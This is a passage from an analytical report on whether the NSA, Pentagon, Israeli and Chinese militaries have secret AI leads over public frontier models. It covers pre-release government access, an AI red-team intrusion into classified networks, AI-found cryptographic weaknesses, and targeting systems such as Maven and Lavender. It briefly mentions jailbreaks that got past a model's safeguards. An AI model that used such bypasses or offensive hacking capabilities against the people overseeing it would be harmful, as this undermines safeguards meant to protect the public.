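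Few officials would benefit from early access. The White House has not published the scheme's detailed framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it on August 4. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Some testers could therefore learn what a model can do before it reached the classified network that thousands of analysts use.

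Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. The government would then have no access to a model for much of the time it spends inside the company. The America First Policy Institute wants to close this gap by having companies disclose such models earlier. The framework does not cover open models.

### Whether the scheme operates

The framework was ready by the order's early August deadline. The companies that attended a White House meeting about it agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

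Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and intended to use it. He described many conversations with frontier AI companies but didn't name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government system or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks don't show that the scheme was fully operating.

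The framework still seemed unfinished in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the White House was still working with companies to put it into practice. Officials had not let companies photograph the final document, so staff were working from memory. One person involved summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. No public record shows that any model has completed the 30-day process.

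Officials can get early access to models through voluntary agreements with companies, under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

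The centre was reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in late June, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners that day and released it to the public on July 9. The request therefore gave anyone in government who already had the model 13 more days of access before the public.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary only in name, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official is right about the order, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The think tank is critical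 of the administration, but OpenAI's own account supports its argument in the case of GPT-5.6.

CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House denied that it approves releases. If officials can hold back a public release, they can lengthen their lead over the public without having a better model.

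Outsiders may find future leads harder to measure. They could compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 because a British institute published its tests. After Trump's order, it became doubtful whether the American testing centre could still publish its findings, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic has sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 since June. Both have the same base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block help with areas like hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is only for approved users.

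One kind of safeguard is a blocking classifier, a program meant to detect and stop dangerous requests or answers. An NSA analyst using Mythos and a member of the public using Fable should get about equally good translations or mathematical proofs. If both ask for a working attack on a piece of software, Mythos may write it while Fable's safeguards block the answer.

Government users are ahead mainly in what they are allowed to do with the models. The jailbreaks that led to the June shutdown support this, because a user can't unlock an ability that a model doesn't have. OpenAI uses a similar approach within a single model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users who seem to pose a high risk.

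An approved user may still be ahead of the public at hacking as long as the safeguards hold, even if both have the newest model.

Any lead the government has in capability shrinks as public models improve, but its permission to make requests that are blocked for the public can last for years or end as soon as a company changes its rules. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualified security professionals. Each level includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, with fewer blocked requests. A private security firm can therefore apply for much the same advantage over the public that the NSA has.

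## Cases where a private AI finding met secret knowledge

The NSA specialises in breaking codes and getting into other countries' computer networks. If it had AI years ahead of private companies' models, it would almost certainly have used that AI for both. By 2026 it should then have known most of what a company's model could find in either field. Several findings that year allow a rough test of this.

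### The red-team test on classified networks

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd told Warner that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, according to an *Economist* report quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026).

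A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, Defense One reported. The official said the work was part of a red-team test, an authorised attack on the agency's own networks to find their weaknesses. That account doesn't make clear how many systems Mythos entered or how quickly.

The version the testers used is also unclear. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* names Mythos 5. But the testers seem more likely to have used Mythos Preview, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke, and the red teams got their access through Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview in April.

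If the NSA had already had an equally good AI hacker, its red teams would presumably have tried it on these networks, and staff would have closed the easiest routes in. Mythos would then have taken longer to break in. If Warner's account is roughly right, the red teams probably had no comparable tool.

The result has other possible explanations. Staff may have known about the flaws and not fixed them, since updating an isolated network is slow. The NSA's own hackers may have had a better tool that they kept from the red teams. The testers must have given Mythos a starting point inside the isolated networks, which could have made the job much easier. The test is moderate evidence against a secret lead in AI hacking tools, and it would be stronger if anyone had published human testers' times on the same networks.

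### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's public-key cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for civilian cryptography in the United States, was considering HAWK as one of its "post-quantum" standards.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving it removes far more than half the work. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64.

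The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Claude also sped up a known attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither finding affects systems in use, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

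The HAWK case is weak evidence of what the NSA knew, because outsiders would have seen the same silence whether or not the agency had already found the attack. If it had, it could have kept quiet without consequence, since nobody was using HAWK yet.

The price matters more, because $10 million would pay for 100 such searches at $100,000 each. An agency with an equally good model even a year earlier could have accumulated many unpublished attacks, and it would have been unlikely to overlook the cryptography that protects most of the internet.

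### The weaknesses disclosed in December

On December 2, the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that affected some cryptography already in use. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

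Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

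Many people confused these weaknesses with research that Anthropic had published on November 30. That research described a quantum computer attack on the new post-quantum standards that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The companies say the two findings are unrelated.

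The December weaknesses probably concern elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies. Everyone using a particular curve starts from the same public point on it, G. A user chooses a secret number k and follows a fixed rule for adding points to add G to itself k times. The result, kG, is the public key. An attacker has to work backwards from kG to k. With the best general attack in the open literature, this takes about

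√(2^256) = 2^128 steps

on a 256-bit curve, and 2^192 steps on a 384-bit one.

The NSA's guidance told operators to look for any elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. Schneier (2026) took this to mean, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that someone had weakened the smaller curves, and later heard from "a reliable source" that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, also suspected the 256-bit curves. Valsorda thought the attack worked on ordinary computers because the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum ones.

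The New York Times' sources also pointed to elliptic curves. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that the sources said Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November. The guidance alone would be weak evidence because, as Matishak and Martin point out, it doesn't state that the listed algorithms are weak, and the NSA had not approved any of them for its most sensitive systems.

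Schneier explains that cryptographers also call an algorithm "broken" if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness. An attack that took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128 would count, although no existing computer could complete it.

### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. This "spooked the NSA", and officials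 feared that China might steal the work.

Accounts differ on how far the agency went. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the research and wanted a "first look" at future findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) notes that the agency disputed the reports on December 8. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

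### Whether the NSA already knew

Schneier once thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA knew attacks on elliptic curves that academics did not. Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that AI companies found one of them. The post is speculative, but much of its evidence is public.

In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms. The new list required elliptic curves to have 192 bits of security but accepted 128 bits from RSA. The agency also advised suppliers that still used RSA not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. It cited quantum computers, but a large quantum computer would also break RSA, and nobody was close to building one. Wang is also suspicious of the agency's confidence in P-384 in 2026. New attacks tend to improve, so an agency that had only just learned of this one should have worried about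 the larger curves too.

All this has innocent explanations. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, accepts that the agency had begun to worry about quantum computers. A supplier that expected to adopt post-quantum cryptography would waste money by switching to elliptic curves first. Larger curves also have a wide safety margin. If an attack cut the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^80, and reduced the exponent for P-384 in the same proportion, breaking P-384 would still take 2^120 steps.

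| Event | If the NSA already knew | If it did not know | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 dropped in 2015 | Likely, to protect its own secrets | Possible, as preparation for quantum computers | Knew, slightly |
| Presidential order in June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 or later to protect their main systems | Possible, since earlier deadlines might reveal the secret | Likely | Did not know, slightly |
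| Urgent advice in December | Likely, because other countries could soon find the attack | Likely, for the same reason | Neither |
| Reported request to pause research | Likely, to protect a method it was using | Likely, to keep a new method from China | Neither |
| British official calls the discovery new | Possible | Likely | Did not know, slightly |

The British statement came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. On December 3 he told journalists that the discovery "is new" and "is valid", according to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

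Whitehouse may have meant only that the discovery was new to the public, or that it was separate from the research Anthropic had published that Monday. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. If the NSA had known for years without telling its British colleagues, he could have called it new in good faith. If he knew about an older secret, he would have had a reason to hide it. But he could have confirmed the discovery without calling it new, so his use of the word is some evidence that it was.

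An illustrative calculation shows how much his statement might matter. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that the NSA already knew, or odds of 3 to 7. If the agency did not know, there is perhaps a 90% chance that a British official would call the discovery new. If it did know, the chance is perhaps 60%, for the reasons above. The likelihood ratio is

0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3

and the new odds are

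3/7 × 2/3 = 2/7

The belief falls from 30% to about 22%. Someone who thinks officials would rarely use the word falsely would replace the 60% with 30%, and their belief would fall to about 13%. The percentages are invented, but one word from one official wouldn't settle the question under any reasonable choice of them.

### What codebreaking reveals about AI

Even proof that the NSA had known about the weakness since 2015 would not show that it had advanced AI, because the transformer behind today's language models did not appear until 2017. The NSA's mathematicians would have found the weakness with older methods, just as people at GCHQ and IBM made their secret discoveries in the 1970s.

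In a smaller case, the NSA certainly knew the secret first. The agency supplied the "seeds", or starting numbers, for P-256 and related curves in the 1990s and never explained where they came from. Some cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (October 2026), an AI-written summary of a podcast, described how an internal version of Claude had traced the seeds in under 30 minutes. It tried likely random number generators from the period, on the guess that an ordinary one had produced the seeds. The NSA had kept the secret for more than 25 years, but it didn't need AI to know how its own staff had chosen the seeds.

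Learning that an agency didn't know about the weakness would tell us more than learning that it did. Two companies found the weakness within about a month of each other, if the New York Times' dates are right, so an agency with an equally good model and a strong interest in codes would probably have found it too. This evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had heard a rumour about where to look. A secret model might also have missed this weakness and found others.

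The reported alarm about the models' speed is more direct evidence about AI, because the NSA could have known about a weak curve for decades and still been surprised that a company's model could find it. An agency that had been running a better model for years would already have seen how quickly AI could do this kind of mathematics, and would have had good reason to speed up the move to new cryptography before the companies called. VandeHei's account of that surprise is based on private conversations, but it matches what the NSA's research chief said publicly about ChatGPT in 2023.

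## Specialised military systems with no public counterpart

The strongest case for a secret lead in AI is based on data. Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold drone video and recordings of foreign radars, submarine noise and tapped phone calls that no company can collect. The systems they build from this material often have no public equivalent, which is also true of the AI pilots of the X-62A.

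### How secret data can beat a better model

Suppose a navy wants to tell a fishing boat's radar from a warship's. Its recordings show that the fishing boat's pulses come 1,000 microseconds apart on average and the warship's 1,002, and that measurements of either vary with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. The best rule is to call anything above 1,001 a warship. If the two radars are equally common and the measurements follow a normal distribution, the rule is right

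Φ((1,002 − 1,000) / (2 × 1)) = Φ(1) = 84%

of the time, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the average. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation and raises the figure to Φ(2), or about 98%.

The numbers are invented, but the rule takes one line of code. A frontier model that had never seen the recordings would have to guess and would be right half the time. If the navy gave it the recordings, it could work out the same rule. The advantage therefore comes from owning the data, which the owner can combine with any model.

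In the NSA's speech experiments, training on secret recordings likewise closed most of the gap in accuracy between intercepted calls and public speech.

Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, apply the argument to warfare in general. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the NSA, and Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago. They write that it is "not necessary to have the latest or most advanced model" and that small models built from good data often do as well as frontier models on a particular job. In Iraq in 2007, for example, the NSA combined intercepted messages with satellite images and reports from raids. Processing this data near the fighting cut the time needed to get information to soldiers from days or weeks to hours or minutes.

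They also point out that smaller specialised models found some of the same security flaws as Mythos. This is weaker support if somebody had told the small models where to look.

Secret data can also be scarce or poor. Grossman and Goldman call the lack of large amounts of good data a fundamental limitation in warfighting, and the NSA had only seven known couriers' phones to train SKYNET on. An agency also needs somewhere to train its models. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centres.

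### Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot to pick out people and objects in drone video and satellite images. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Google left in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and that the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. The Pentagon and its contractors trained the image-recognition programs on military footage, including thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The programs were first used in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites.

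Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data on one screen, including phone locations, social media, radar and infrared images, according to the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). In the war with Iran, officers used the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

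Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant command had it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

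The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed, but they don't show how many of the targets were the right ones or how many the armed forces would have struck without Maven. Toh and Ayoub say that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Officials told the New York Times that the United States was responsible for the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 170 people on the first day of the war. Their account doesn't establish whether Maven helped choose the target.

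During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, people misjudged who was in the vehicle, but Maven would still pass an image-recognition test because it recognised the vehicle correctly.

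Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven came into use, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise, if any, was due to the software.

Maven's image recognition grew out of the Toronto researchers' published work. Companies had neither the drone footage nor a reason to look for militants in it.

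Maven's language tools also come from companies. Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Reuters report cited by The Jerusalem Post. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

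Other accounts of the switch differ. In early October, BBC sources said the armed forces had still been using Claude to analyse data the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). A week later, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, thought it unclear whether the replacements were adequate. Michael and Palantir both had reasons to call the change painless, but all these accounts describe one company's model being replaced by another's.

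Maven does not put military staff ahead in everyday AI. An unnamed official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect it to their email.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's main signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed this. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had also described the project in a public lecture in 2024 and introduced himself as its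 leader.

The unit did not start out ahead of publicly available systems. Sayedoff said the army set up a team to study the technology after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI refused the unit direct access to its model, and the models then available could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The unit made its breakthrough after the Gaza war began in October 2023, when language-model experts from private companies joined it as reservists. One security source said the reservists brought knowledge that only a few companies in the world had.

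The intercepted speech was the unit's real advantage, because transcripts of everyday conversations in Palestinian dialect hardly exist online. A model can learn how people talk even from a call with no intelligence value, such as one in which someone says they are waiting outside a school.

One source put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic. The developers of Fanar, a public Arabic model, used more than half a trillion, according to Nature Middle East. The unit therefore had less Arabic text overall than Fanar's developers, but more of the kind it needed.

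A rough calculation suggests that computing power was not the obstacle. The usual rule of thumb is

training computation = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. If the model has 7 billion parameters and each Arabic word becomes two tokens, training would take 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11) = 8.4 × 10^21 operations. A hundred H100s running at 40% of full speed could do that in about two and a half days. The model's size is a guess, but one ten times as large would still take less than a month on the same chips.

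The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had put it into use. The investigation gives no accuracy figures. According to NZ Herald, two former senior officers said an internal audit found that some of the army's other Arabic AI systems misunderstood important slang. Secret recordings should have helped most with slang. Senior commanders also received reports that didn't identify which findings came from analysts and which from AI, so they had trouble judging either.

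The army also has a more ordinary chatbot. Genie runs on the army's closed network and uses retrieval-augmented generation, according to Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*. Companies use the same published method to let chatbots search their files.

### Lavender

Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, considers Unit 8200's language model neither the first nor the most dangerous Israeli military use of AI, and points to the systems that help choose targets in Gaza. One of these, Lavender, listed tens of thousands of Palestinians whom the army suspected of belonging to militant groups. It looked for characteristics it had learned to associate with membership.

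+972 Magazine, citing intelligence sources, reported that the army bombed many of the people on the list, usually at home with their families. The program had a known error rate of 10%. Sources called the human review a "rubber stamp" and said soldiers treated the program's output like a person's decision. Asked about the language model, an army spokesperson said professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of such tools.

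If the 10% means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, a list of 30,000 would contain 3,000 mistakes. That list would still be far more accurate than SKYNET's, on which only about one in 200 flagged people would have been a courier. But SKYNET's task was harder, because couriers were much rarer among Pakistan's phone users than militants were in Gaza. The 10% also doesn't measure how many militants the program missed, and it depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

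Lavender's general approach, learning from known examples to score everyone else, is decades old. Public researchers use it to detect fraud and predict disease. No company has a comparable system because none has comprehensive surveillance of Gaza or would have any lawful use for the list Lavender produces.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russian forces jam the radio signals that Ukrainian pilots use to steer their drones. Grossman and Goldman describe a way around this called pixel-lock:

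1. A pilot flies the drone towards its target by radio while it is still beyond the reach of the jammers.
2. The pilot marks the target, such as a tank, in the drone's video.
3. In each new frame, the software scores small patches of the image by how likely they are to show the marked object.
4. The drone steers towards the best match and repeats the process until it hits something.

Once a drone has used pixel-lock to lock on to its target, it no longer needs the radio link. Grossman and Goldman credit the technique with defeating Russian jamming, but they give no hit rate. They note that more expensive systems have had pixel-lock since the 1970s. The lower price is new, and it allows the American company Auterion and its Ukrainian partner, Vyriy Drone, to mass-produce drones that use it.

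Pixel-lock has a partial public counterpart, because consumer drones can already follow and film a cyclist. Armed forces had automatic trackers decades before hobbyists could buy such drones, probably because few civilians would have paid for a tracker. This long lead in using the technology is weak evidence about who has the better software today.

Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine did worse. They made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming, according to Toh and Ayoub. Some newer military projects also depend on general-purpose models. In a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms, one successful team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

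### Whether "ahead" means anything without a rival

People who believe military AI is ahead can reasonably say that Maven does something no public system does, and that this is what being ahead means. Grossman and Goldman similarly count collecting the data and getting a model into a working weapon as part of military advantage, and they judge a drone's software by whether the drone hits the tank.

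The objection is that a lead in years is measured to the date when others catch up, and that date never comes if nobody outside attempts the task. Counting this as a lead would put a hospital infinitely far ahead of every other hospital at predicting its own patients' illnesses. That ability is valuable, but it doesn't show that the hospital has better doctors.

An army that can find a tank in poor drone video has an advantage in battle, but as with the AI pilots, this is not evidence that it has a better frontier model.

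A more useful question is how long capable outsiders would need to build such a system with the same data. Unit 8200 came close to testing this. Experts from companies began joining the unit in October 2023, and it was training its model by the second half of 2024. They took roughly a year to get that far, though nobody has shown that the finished model worked well.

A system built for military use isn't necessarily good. The US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that would use AI to help soldiers interpret their surroundings. The work didn't produce an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract.

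### Ways to judge a lead

Even when an agency's results are secret, the age of its methods gives a rough indication of whether it is ahead of public research. If a leaked or published description shows the agency using a technique years after academics published it, the agency's method was not ahead at that time.

| System | Method | Method available | Known military use or development |
|---|---|---|---|
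| Maven's image recognition | Deep networks | 2012 | 2017 |
| Unit 8200's model | Large language model | First GPT in 2018 | In training in 2024 |
| Lavender | Learning from labelled examples | Decades earlier | Gaza war |
| Ukraine's drones | Pixel-lock | 1970s, in costlier systems | War with Russia |

None of these systems is known to have relied on a method ahead of public research, but the sample is small. Unclassified Pentagon spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023, and the armed forces keep their inventories secret. An agency would guard a new method more closely than an old one, so the best systems may be missing from the table.

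A shared benchmark would be more informative, but a test on public data wouldn't measure what a military system gained from training on secret data. Outsiders, meanwhile, can't take part in a test that uses secret data. A tester with a security clearance could solve this by running several systems on the same secret recordings. Suppose a public speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong, the same program gets 15% wrong after training on secret recordings, and the agency's own system gets 12% wrong. Training data would account for 25 points of the agency's 28-point advantage, and the agency's methods for the other 3.

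The tester could then repeat the exercise with each new public model. If, 18 months later, one reached 12% after the same secret training, the agency's lead in methods would have been 18 months. Maven's users already compare commercial models on real work, but Michael has reported no scores, only which ones they like and which is fastest.

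## What procurement records show about China's armed forces

China's government might find it easier than the US government would to build and protect a secret AI lead, because it can give orders to companies, censor the press and punish staff who talk. But China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published thousands of procurement notices for AI.

China's military-civil fusion policy, which began in 2007, encourages civilian companies and universities to do defence work so that the PLA can use their technology. The policy could help the PLA get a company's best model, but it also implies that civilians have technology the PLA lacks.

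### What the PLA buys and from whom

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, has done much of the research on these notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract announcements that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

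Most contracts were small. The 2,090 announcements that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The hardware for xAI's Grok 3 would have cost ten times as much as all these contracts combined. CSET judged in an earlier study that the PLA was spending about as much on AI as the US military, so the announcements probably cover only a small part of its AI budget.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines an earlier stage of buying, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out prototypes. It wanted AI to find American ships and submarines, produce deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once.

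One request was for AI to test encryption methods. It mentioned the family of ciphers that includes DES, and apparently a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old messages it has collected.

The requests don't show whether any of these systems worked. With secret sonar recordings, the PLA could be well ahead of the public at finding submarines, for the same reason Maven has no public equivalent.

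### Which models the PLA asks for

When PLA units want a language model, they ask for ones that Chinese companies sell or give away. Most of the models they name are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers set during training and anyone can download and run the model. The examples below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news report on a congressional investigation.

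| Date of notice | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Training range for hacking, including "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, writing documents and analysing flight paths |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Command information system |
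| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software on a network with no internet access |

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

A PLA unit can download an open-weight model the day it is released, without the contract and clearance that an American agency would need to get Claude. The unit may still have to wait for a supplier to build a system around the model. If that takes three to six months, the lag would be close to the five to eight months that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o took to reach American classified networks.

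Chinese military researchers also use American models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which used distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Its report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes how researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. They published the work in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old. A unit with access to a secret frontier model would have had a much better source of training data.

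The PLA may also have early access to Zhipu's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but IANS notes that they did not say what the visitors discussed.

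### Attempts to buy Nvidia chips

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a particular AI chip. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), buyers kept seeking Nvidia chips after the United States restricted their export.

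| Nvidia chip | Records that name it |
|---|---|
| A100 | 177 |
| A800, a version of the A100 made to comply with the first restrictions | 70 |
| H100 | 58 |
| H800, a similar version of the H100 | 17 |

The records show some of the ways around the restrictions. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. One supplier switched from food trading to chip distribution in a single day. The PLA's logistics force agreed to rent up to $2.8 million of computing time from a Chinese company, which meant it didn't have to buy the chips.

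The restrictions did cause failed tenders and shortages, so a record that names a chip doesn't prove that the buyer got it.

The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million and paid for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each computer held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the cluster would have 3,792 chips. A 100-day training run on all of them would use about 3% of the computation that went into Grok 3. At Berg and Ho's price, $55 million would buy only about 1,200 H100s, and a 100-day run on those would use 1%.

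Other purchases were far smaller. The research laboratory that named DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2025 wanted 16 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

These purchases would suit a military that runs public models and trains small ones. A university that needs 16 chips may not know about a secret laboratory with 100,000, so the purchases are weaker evidence against a secret programme than the American chip shortage of May 2026, which affected the agencies most likely to have one.

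### What the tenders leave out
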